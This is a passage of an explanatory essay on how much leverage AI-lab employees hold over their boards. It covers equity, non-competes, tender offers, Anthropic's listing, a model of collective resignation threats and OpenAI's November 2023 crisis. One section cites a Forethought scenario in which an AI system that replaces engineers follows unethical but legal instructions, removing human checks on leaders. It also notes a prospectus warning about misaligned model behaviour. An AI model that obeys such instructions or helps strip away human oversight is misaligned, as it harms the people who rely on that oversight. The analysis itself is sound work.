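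OpenAI backed down six days after the first report. It told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. The main exception was for agreements in which OpenAI had made the same promise in return. A contributor to *OpenAI fallout*, a LessWrong forum discussion, pointed out that "most" could leave out prominent safety researchers, and that anyone still bound could not say so. Hilton and Kokotajlo both spoke openly afterwards, which makes it less likely that many others were still secretly bound, though some individuals could have been.

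After the letter, OpenAI could still decide who took part in its tender offers. A unit in a private company is worth little more than a cancelled one if nobody may buy it. CNBC reported in June 2024 that some tender offers had capped sales at $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff. Later that month OpenAI gave both groups the same terms.

### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set time after leaving. In the invented example, the three-month bar accounts for $330,000 of the cost of accepting the rival's offer: $80,000 in lost salary and $250,000 in shares that would otherwise have vested at the rival.

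California has treated noncompete clauses as void since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code now voids almost any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession. A law in force since January 2024 extends the rule to contracts signed in other states and lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce one. The main exception is for owners who sell a business, so a lab that buys a startup can still restrict the startup's founders. There is no national ban, because a federal court in Texas struck down the one the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 2024 before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

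Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco can start at a rival the day after they resign, but they are not allowed to take code or confidential results with them. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and accused him of copying its files before a planned move to OpenAI.

Courts in the United Kingdom will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. No statute sets a maximum length. Six months is common for senior staff, and a court may accept a year. British employers also use garden leave, in which the employee spends a long notice period at home on full pay and can't start another job.

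*Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of six months, or a year for some senior researchers, and paid them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, said people at DeepMind contacted him every week asking how to get out of their contracts. Google said it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market.

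Researchers who are paid while they wait to join a rival don't lose salary, but they can still lose a lot of money if the rival's shares are rising. In the earlier example of two engineers who joined Anthropic a year apart with identical $1.6 million grants, the first grant was worth $10.6 million at the listing and the second $2.2 million. A researcher who accepted Anthropic's offer in August 2025 and then spent a year on paid leave could have missed more than $8 million. A year away also leaves researchers out of date, and some employers won't hold a job open that long.

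The British government may change the rules. In 2023 ministers proposed a three-month limit, but it never became law. A government paper of November 2025 set out several options, including a limit on length, a complete ban and a ban for people who earn less than a set amount. The last option would not help DeepMind's researchers, who would earn too much to qualify. Until Parliament acts, the courts' test of reasonableness remains the law.

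### Tender offers

Vested shares in a private lab give an employee no cash until someone buys them, and the terms of each tender offer determine who may sell and how much. In early 2025, according to *The Information*, Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20 per cent of their equity, to a maximum of $2 million each. The cap most restricted staff with the most equity. Someone with $50 million could sell only 4 per cent of it, while someone with $5 million could sell the full 20 per cent.

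OpenAI's sale in October 2025 was much larger, at $6.6 billion, but only people who had held their shares for more than two years could take part. This kind of rule works like a second vesting cliff. OpenAI has dropped its vesting wait, so recruits start to own equity at once, but if the two-year rule stays, they can't sell any of it until their third year. Someone who resigns after eighteen months leaves with shares they haven't been able to sell, and has to trust the company to include them in a later sale.

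Employees may also choose not to sell. Many of Anthropic's staff kept their shares in the tender offer of spring 2026, according to Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO*. They gained when the company listed, but until then they had less cash to live on if they quit, and more to lose if the company did badly.

### Anthropic's lock-up

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 ended the company's control over who could sell shares to whom, but a lock-up temporarily limited sales. Staff could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). The filing applied that limit to everyone in the first release as a group (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). At 10 per cent, the final figure of 315 million shares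 implies a total of about 3.15 billion. Staff options and RSUs covered 2.8 billion shares, so the total apparently includes unvested awards.

The 315 million shares were worth $26 billion at the offer price. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them staff sold. MarketWatch reports that 857 million shares traded that day, so staff could have sold their whole allowance and still accounted for little more than a third of the trading.

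The seven founders each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering at $83 a share, a price they knew before trading began, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Employees had to sell at the market price, which opened at $111.50, a third more than the founders got. On 24 November the shares closed at $81.91, below the offer price, while at least nine-tenths of staff holdings were still locked up.

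Employees who wait longer to sell their shares can end up worse off. Shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who held on to them, according to Pau in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

Reuters relayed a report in July 2026 that Anthropic had considered preset trading plans for all its employees to avoid suspicions of insider trading. Companies usually require these plans only of top executives and some finance and legal staff, and let everyone else sell in the weeks after each set of results. But a researcher who has seen an unreleased model's test scores may know more about next year's revenue than the finance department. US rules require an ordinary employee to set up such a plan while they have no inside information, then wait at least 30 days before the first sale.

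A preset plan for selling shares would give staff a steady income they could count on when deciding whether to resign. It would also stop them from selling quickly in response to a decision they thought would damage the company. Someone who resigned might no longer be bound by the company's policy, but the lock-up and insider trading law would still apply.

### Departures since the listing

On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what the new wealth would mean for the company. No wave of departures has become public so far. Nolan (2026) spoke to former employees nine days after the listing and, in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company that has at times struggled to keep its safety-minded culture as it has grown. Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on the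 first day of trading, but he had resigned two months earlier.

Two weeks is too short to tell, and most staff have strong reasons to wait. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The short tenure mainly reflects rapid hiring, but it also means that half the staff have vested less than a fifth of their first grant.

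A recruit who joined nine months before the listing with a $1.6 million grant, priced at the $350 billion valuation of the spring tender offer, would have held a grant worth about $5.8 million at the listing, allowing 15 per cent for dilution. About $1.1 million of it would have vested. If the 10 per cent limit applied to the whole grant, the recruit could have sold about $580,000 on the first day, before tax. A recruit who resigned the next morning would have forfeited $4.7 million.

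Earlier listings suggest that some departures will come later. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American technology firms that completed a listing with firms that filed for one and then withdrew. Skilled inventors left the listed firms in larger numbers, and those who stayed became less productive, though the firms also attracted new inventors. Few of those firms were growing nearly as fast as Anthropic, where staff will stay longer for their unvested shares if the share price keeps rising. Departures in the months after the 2026 results, when 1.7 billion more shares come out of lock-up, will be a better test than those in the first fortnight.

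### Two effects of wealth

Savings free staff to quit on principle. They also make pay a weaker reason to stay, so staff may leave for other reasons, such as exhaustion or wanting to start their own company.

Both effects are much stronger for early employees. Suppose again that each doubling of wealth matters equally to a person, and that two Anthropic employees each have $4.7 million in unvested shares. The first has $1.5 million in other wealth, so staying would roughly quadruple their wealth. The second has $50 million, so staying would add 9 per cent. By this measure, the same unvested shares matter about sixteen times as much to the first employee. A lab can keep a recent recruit with ordinary grants, but it would have to pay far more to keep someone who joined in 2021.

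The best-known resignations on principle only partly support the idea that wealth makes them possible. Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity there vested, although his OpenAI equity may have made leaving easier. The Google researchers fit the idea better. Lists of resignations also leave out everyone who wanted to resign but couldn't afford to.

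Employees will probably leave Anthropic more often because money no longer keeps them there than on principle. An employee may go years without seeing a decision bad enough to resign over, but tiredness and tempting new projects are common. Those who leave because they no longer need the money would go whatever the board decided, so the directors can bargain only with those who would stay if the board changed its mind. Having enough money to leave makes those employees' threat to resign more believable.

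## When a collective threat can move a board

A collective threat is a joint statement by many employees that they will or may leave unless a decision changes. It can work even if nobody resigns, as long as the directors think that enough of the signers would leave and that losing them would do more harm than changing the decision.

### What the board compares

In its simplest form, a board yields when

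*p × L > G*

A board should give way when *pL* > *G*, where *p* is the probability that the signers will leave if the board holds firm, *L* is the loss their departure would cause, and *G* is what the board gains by holding firm. Suppose a lab's directors have cancelled a product and think the decision is worth $20 billion. If losing the signers would cost $100 billion, the directors should give way once they put the chance of a walkout above 20 per cent. If the lab could replace the signers within months and losing them would cost only $30 billion, the directors should hold firm unless that chance is above 67 per cent.

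Departures are rarely all or nothing. The directors might see a 30 per cent chance that half the staff leave, at a cost of $80 billion, and a 50 per cent chance that a tenth leave, at a cost of $5 billion. The expected loss is then $26.5 billion, and they should yield. If they instead put those chances at 20 and 60 per cent, the expected loss is $19 billion, and they should not yield. A fairly small change in the directors' beliefs can reverse the outcome, which is why both sides work so hard to influence those beliefs.

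If a board gives way to one staff letter, another becomes more likely, so holding firm protects more than the decision at issue. Directors may also care about more than money. A director who thinks a product could cause a catastrophe may want it cancelled no matter how many employees resign. But if those employees would build the same product at a less careful company, their leaving would undermine the director's own aim, which gives the director a reason to give way.

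A board also decides by vote, so the staff don't have to persuade every director. If a seven-member board is split four to three against them, changing one director's vote reverses the decision.

### When the threat is believable

Suppose an engineer has $4 million in unvested equity and a rival offers a $3 million grant to replace it. Leaving would cost the engineer $1 million, before counting the other drawbacks of a move, so a threat to leave over money would be a bluff. Then suppose the board makes a decision that cuts the value of the unvested equity to $1.6 million. The rival's grant is now worth $1.4 million more than the equity, and the threat becomes believable. In this example, the engineer would gain financially by leaving if the lab's share price fell by more than 25 per cent.

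The engineer must also have a reason to stay if the board backs down. The table shows what three engineers with the same unvested equity would do if they cared only about money.

| Rival's grant | If the board holds firm (equity worth $1.6 million) | If the board yields (equity worth $4 million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | stays | stays |
| $3 million | leaves | stays |
| $5 million | leaves | leaves |

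Only the engineer with the $3 million offer gives the board a reason to yield. Generous rival offers therefore strengthen a collective threat up to a point, but if they are too generous, staff simply leave the lab.

Each employee's best choice can also depend on what colleagues do. If the board's decision alone would reduce the engineer's equity to $3.2 million, the engineer does better to stay than to accept a $3 million offer. But if half the staff leave, the lab's prospects worsen and the equity might fall to $1.6 million. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are then both stable outcomes, and employees who would all prefer to stay may leave because they expect the others to.

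Conviction, as well as money, can make a threat believable. Some people will accept a large financial loss over a decision they think is wrong, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI. It is harder for a board to estimate how many of its staff would do the same than to work out what their shares are worth.

### How signatures spread

Few people want to be the only one to sign a letter to their employer's board. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models decisions of this kind by giving each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that threshold, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

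If ten workers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the worker with a threshold of 0 signs without waiting for anyone. The worker who needs one earlier signer signs next, then the worker who needs two, until all ten have signed. If the second worker's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the letter would fail after one signature because nobody else would be willing to sign second.

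Granovetter's general rule is

*r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*

where *r(t)* is the proportion of people who have joined by a given time and *F* gives the proportion whose thresholds are at or below that level. If 60 per cent have signed by Tuesday, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will have signed by Wednesday. The process stops when a round adds nobody.

The result can be just as sensitive in a large group. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (how widely the thresholds vary) is 12, about four people join under the rule, but if it is 13, all 100 eventually do. The wider spread means a few more people are willing to go early, and each of them brings in others.

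A lab employee's threshold, the number of colleagues who must sign a collective threat before they will, probably depends partly on wealth and job security. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, an early employee who has already sold shares can more easily risk signing first, while a recent recruit with little vested equity may wait. An engineer on an H-1B visa has a further reason to wait, because someone who loses a job normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change visa status or leave the country.

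Organisers can overcome a gap in the thresholds by keeping the names private until enough people have signed. Suppose the organiser of the failed letter had promised to publish it only if all ten workers signed. Each worker would have known that their name would appear with nine others or not at all. None of them needed more than nine others, so all ten could have signed at once.

The model also implies that a board can learn only so much from a long list of names. Granovetter warned against inferring people's views from what a crowd does, because two nearly identical groups can behave very differently. If 90 per cent of a lab's staff sign a letter, some may feel strongly and others may have signed because everyone around them had. A letter with three names doesn't prove that the rest of the staff are content.

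In the model, people react only to those who have already signed. Real employees also guess what will happen next, and some will sign early because they expect a letter to succeed.

### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that is getting worse (exit) and trying to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and argue.

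Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague then publicly put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization", as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

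Resignations (exit) can weaken protest from inside an organisation (voice). Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so fewer people remain to complain. If a lab has 100 employees who would sign a letter about safety and 60 of them resign one at a time over two years, the board never faces more than a handful of departures at once, and only 40 potential signers remain.

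A collective threat avoids that loss by making exit conditional. Employees stay and speak, but the possibility that they will leave gives the directors a reason to listen. If employees lack a good outside option (their best alternative to staying), a letter is only a request. But if leaving is too easy, people may go before anyone has organised a letter.

### What makes a threat stronger

A collective threat to leave is stronger when one employer can hire everyone than when staff have separate job offers. Such an offer spares people the search for a job, keeps teams together and removes the fear of being left behind. Microsoft made one to OpenAI's staff in 2023. The new employer has to replace a good part of the unvested equity, sponsor visas and have enough computing power for the recruits to do their work.

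Few companies could now make such an offer to the staff of the most valuable labs. Anthropic's unearned restricted stock units were worth $85 billion at its listing price, more than the company raised in its record offering. If a board's decision halved the share price, a rival would need about $42 billion to match the remaining value. A rival could more easily afford to hire a few hundred key people.

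How much a signature adds to a collective threat to quit depends on the signer's skills. Losing 50 of the people who run its largest training projects might set a lab back months, but the lab could replace 50 employees in a more common occupation before customers noticed. A board that only counts signatures could therefore badly misjudge the loss.

Speed matters because a board given six months can recruit replacements, negotiate with people individually and let tempers cool. A long notice period or a non-compete clause, which some staff in London have, gives the lab more time. But employees who rush may sign before they know why the board acted.

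A demand works best if the directors can meet it and everyone can tell whether they have. A board can reinstate an executive or withdraw a contract in a single vote. But if a letter asks for a "better safety culture", the directors can agree, announce a review and change very little. Making several demands also makes the signers easier to divide. Suppose 400 people mainly want a contract withdrawn and 200 mainly want new directors. If the board withdraws the contract, it may satisfy two-thirds of them and end the threat.

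Executives and team leaders who join the threat make a walkout more practical. They know who works well together, and their juniors may feel safer signing after them. The board would also rely on them to run the company during a dispute. But a signature is weaker evidence that an employee would resign if the employee signed because their manager did, or because a manager was collecting names.

### Signing is cheaper than resigning

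An employee who signs a letter keeps their salary and continues to vest shares, both of which they would usually give up by resigning. The wording often makes signing even less risky, because a person who writes that they "may" leave hasn't promised to do so. Once most colleagues have signed, refusing may be more awkward than signing.

In 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, according to the Korean forum post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Signing did not commit anyone to leave their job, so the number is poor evidence of how many would resign over the issue.

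Staff can make a threat more convincing by taking steps that would be difficult or embarrassing to reverse. They can set a deadline, accept written offers from another employer, or give a lawyer signed resignations to deliver if the deadline passes. A few senior people can also resign immediately.

A board that suspects a bluff can wait to see whether anyone resigns. Suppose the directors think there is a 60 per cent chance that the threat is real, and that a real threat has a 50 per cent chance of producing at least one resignation within three days. If three days pass without one, the chance that the threat is real falls to 43 per cent. With $100 billion to lose if the threat is real and $20 billion to gain if it is a bluff, the directors should still yield. Waiting would make sense only if it could change their decision and would do little harm. It could do a lot of harm if one respected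 engineer resigned, because others might follow.

The directors can also check whether the rival has issued contracts or only made an announcement, and whether it has said anything about visas and unvested shares. Private conversations with key employees may help, but employees have reason to exaggerate their resolve to a director and to play it down to a manager who controls their next promotion.

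The directors can test the threat more directly by offering key employees money to stay. Offering $5 million each to the 50 people who run the most important projects would cost at most $250 million, a small sum beside a possible $100 billion loss. If most accept, the lab keeps its scarcest skills and the remaining signers lose much of their leverage. If most refuse, the directors have good evidence that the threat is real. The offers may also have angered the employees who didn't receive one.

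### Whether AI weakens staff leverage

AI is starting to weaken the assumption behind everything above, that a lab can't make its next model without its staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By September the share was over 90 per cent, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

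Code output is a limited measure, because a lab also needs people to decide what to build. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated their own output, and the median answer was about four times what they could produce without AI, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high.

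Claude has also begun to take over parts of the research. It led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, by a measure the company published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figure was 1 per cent in March, according to Soni (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time, nearly six for each employee it had at its listing. People still worked with AI on most of the research, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

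Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. By April 2026, Anthropic's best model made it run about 52 times as fast.

In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

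Automated research reduces *L* in the inequality. Suppose 1,000 researchers could delay a lab's next model by a year if they left, and each month of delay would cost $5 billion. The loss would be $60 billion. If AI agents directed by 100 remaining colleagues could cut the delay to three months, the loss would fall to $15 billion. A board that gains $20 billion by holding firm should then do so, even if it is certain that all 1,000 will leave.

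Automation may also make leaving less attractive. A researcher who relies on a lab's unreleased model loses access to it when they resign, and might get less done with a rival's weaker model. The rival should then be willing to pay them somewhat less.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes this argument much further. Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. If leaders could replace these people with AI systems that obeyed only the leaders, strikes and civil disobedience might stop working. Inside a lab, AI could replace the human researchers, leaving only a few executives with access to the most capable models. In one of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers ask for extra ethical limits on the system that will replace senior engineers, but managers successfully argue that the limits would reduce productivity, so the system follows unethical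 instructions as long as they are legal.

Like threats to leave, speaking out would become less effective, because fewer people would know what a lab was doing and be able to object or alert outsiders. Forethought is describing AI that surpasses top human experts, and in August Claude was far from replacing Anthropic's staff. But staff could lose much of their leverage before full automation, since a board only needs to believe that the lab could manage without the people threatening to leave.

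AI may also make it harder to organise a letter. One Anthropic employee said work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors" between colleagues. People now ask Claude instead, and the employee called each of these requests "a lost bid for human collaboration". A person's threshold for signing depends on what they see their colleagues do and how far they trust them, so it may be harder to find a second signer when colleagues talk less.

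### The experts who remain

Automation could instead make a few people more powerful. When AI does most of the execution, choosing the right experiments and spotting wrong results become the scarce skills. Anthropic says human researchers are still better at both, and it expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. If 50 people directed 30,000 agents, each would be responsible for 600, and a single resignation could disrupt far more work than it would have in 2023.

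Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, partly supports this view. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject. But people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, which suggests that a lab could replace some specialists with less specialised staff.

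The risks in Anthropic's prospectus also suggest that the company will keep needing experts. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude, and that misaligned behaviour by its models could undermine its research. A lab in that position needs people who can tell when a model's work is wrong. If they all left, the remaining managers might keep the agents running without knowing whether to trust the results.

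Experts also know things that would help a competitor. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could speed up other developers. A researcher who resigns still remembers some of it, even if a contract forbids passing it on.

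Anthropic had more than 500 open roles in August 2026, over 60 of them in AI research and engineering, according to Fortune (2026). This is evidence that it still needs researchers, but it doesn't show that the company would struggle to replace any particular one.

A group of 50 experts could coordinate more easily than 5,300 people, but a lab could also buy them off more easily. Paying each expert $100 million to stay would cost $5 billion, little more than a year of Anthropic's stock-based compensation at its third-quarter rate. The lab couldn't afford to make the same offer to 5,300 people.

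The experts' advantage may not last either. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step in 129 cases where a researcher had gone off course. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Using only cases where the researcher had chosen poorly favours the models, but the improvement suggests research judgement is becoming easier to automate. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails.

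Letters signed by most of a lab's staff will probably lose force first, because AI is replacing the ability to carry out work faster than it is replacing judgement. For a time, a threat from a few dozen senior researchers could carry more weight than one from thousands of employees does today. But those researchers would be among the lab's richest staff and might not want what their colleagues want.

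## OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

Much of what outsiders know about those days came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its turn towards profit. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, and the trial began in California in April 2026. Several witnesses had money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, still owned about $7 billion of its shares when he testified, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

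### The board's powers and reasons

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff. A majority could also remove a fellow director by signing a document, without a meeting or warning. Three directors had left earlier in 2023. The remaining six were Altman, Sutskever, the company's president Greg Brockman, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. The outsiders needed Sutskever's vote to reach a majority.

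Sutskever testified in 2025 that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but that this was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

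In a brief public explanation, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. It also said that the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

Examples came out later. McCauley agreed under oath that at least six incidents had contributed to the decision, as Heath reports in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. By her account, Altman had:

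- dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- wrongly said that OpenAI's safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4
- failed to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped a safety review
- released ChatGPT without telling the directors first
- falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board
- misreported legal advice about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review

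Three of the six concern safety reviews, but Toner said in December 2023 that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). Both accounts can be right if the directors worried less about a particular product than about whether they could believe Altman. At the trial, Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

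### Friday to Sunday

Altman learned of the decision a few minutes before it took effect. Microsoft, which had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, learned of it about a minute before the public did. The directors had removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and so did three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

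On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. *The Verge* reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and bring him back, but had then let a deadline pass. The directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Particle News links the end of the talks to the staff letter, but Sutskever placed the proposal on Saturday or Sunday, before the letter became public.

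OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the nonprofit's mission. Toner replied that letting it happen could be consistent with the mission. Legally, she had a point, since the directors' duty was to the mission, but to employees the board sounded willing to sacrifice the company.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated. Murati was trying to rehire them. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and told staff that they stood by their decision. Dozens of employees resigned, according to *The Information*. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at the company.

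### What the letter demanded and threatened

The staff letter became public on Monday morning, 20 November. The signers made three demands:

1. All the current directors must resign.
2. The board must appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd".
3. The board must reinstate Altman and Brockman.

Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Hurd, a former congressman, had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.

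The threat to resign was less definite than many headlines suggested. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, as quoted in FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Later in the letter they wrote more firmly that they would "take this step imminently, unless" the board met their demands, but they set no date.

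Most of the letter was about the directors' conduct. The signers complained that they had repeatedly asked for specific facts and had never received written evidence, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. They also objected to Murati's replacement, repeated Toner's remark about the mission, and called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI. They did not ask for a staff seat on the board, a vote, or any change to the nonprofit's control.

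### How many people signed

Published counts of signatures differ mainly because employees kept signing all day. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500, and the first widely circulated version had 505. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 of 770 employees by the end of Monday. The count of 738 probably dates from a few hours earlier.

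| Stage on Monday 20 November | Signatures | Share of 770 staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reports | 505 | 66% |
| Later in the day | over 700 | over 91% |
| Probably Monday evening | 738 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

Early reports also used different totals for the workforce. Fortune (2023) compared "more than 500" signatures with 700 employees, and FOX Business compared them with roughly 770, so the share of staff who had signed could be about 71 or 65 per cent. Field's figure of more than 750 may include people who signed on Tuesday. At the last count on Monday, 23 employees had not signed.

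### Microsoft's offer

The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft could make that offer more easily than any other company because it already supplied OpenAI's computing and had contractual rights to OpenAI's technology. A team that moved there could therefore have continued much of its work. Microsoft also said it would match OpenAI employees' pay.

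Matching their equity would have been far more expensive. In a text exchange with Altman and Nadella, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares, according to Heath. The lower figure is nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by then. It averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, though early employees held far more than recent ones.

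These messages suggest that Microsoft was seriously considering the move, but they don't show that it had agreed to spend $25 billion. An employee who signed on Monday could not have known how much of their equity Microsoft would replace. In December, *Business Insider* reported that many employees did not want to work at Microsoft. The threat to leave for Microsoft was therefore partly a bluff, but ignoring it was still risky because those employees could go elsewhere. On Monday, Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support because she feared losing researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

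### Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever signed the letter early Monday and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He said in his deposition that he had withdrawn his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He had not changed his mind about Altman's honesty, and at the trial he repeated that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

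He testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He also criticised the other directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice, although he had helped start the process.

After Sutskever's reversal, the board still had a majority against Altman's return. With Altman and Brockman gone, it had four members, and the other three had not changed their position. But Sutskever was the only one who worked at OpenAI and the only leading AI researcher. Without him, three outsiders were trying to run a company whose staff, chief scientist and former interim chief executive had all called for them to resign.

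### The settlement

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, California time.

| What the letter demanded | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| All four directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined |
| Altman's reinstatement | He returned as chief executive, without a board seat |
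| Brockman's reinstatement | He returned to the company, without a board seat |

Altman also accepted an outside investigation of his conduct. His exclusion from the board, which lasted less than four months, was a real concession because a chief executive on the board helps choose its future members.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted on a short timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board with three new directors: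 Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo.

Both sides could quote that summary, because a finding that the conduct did not require dismissal is compatible with the board having good reason to dismiss Altman. OpenAI never published a full report, and *The New Yorker* found in 2026 that WilmerHale had not produced a written one. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who is close to Musk, testified that she was most worried by the failure to tell the public what had really happened.

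Staff got Altman back as chief executive, but never received the written evidence they had asked for. They also gained no formal power over future decisions of this kind and had little say in who joined the board. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and objected to at least two. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had proposed him for the board before and Taylor had described his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict.

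### What moved the directors

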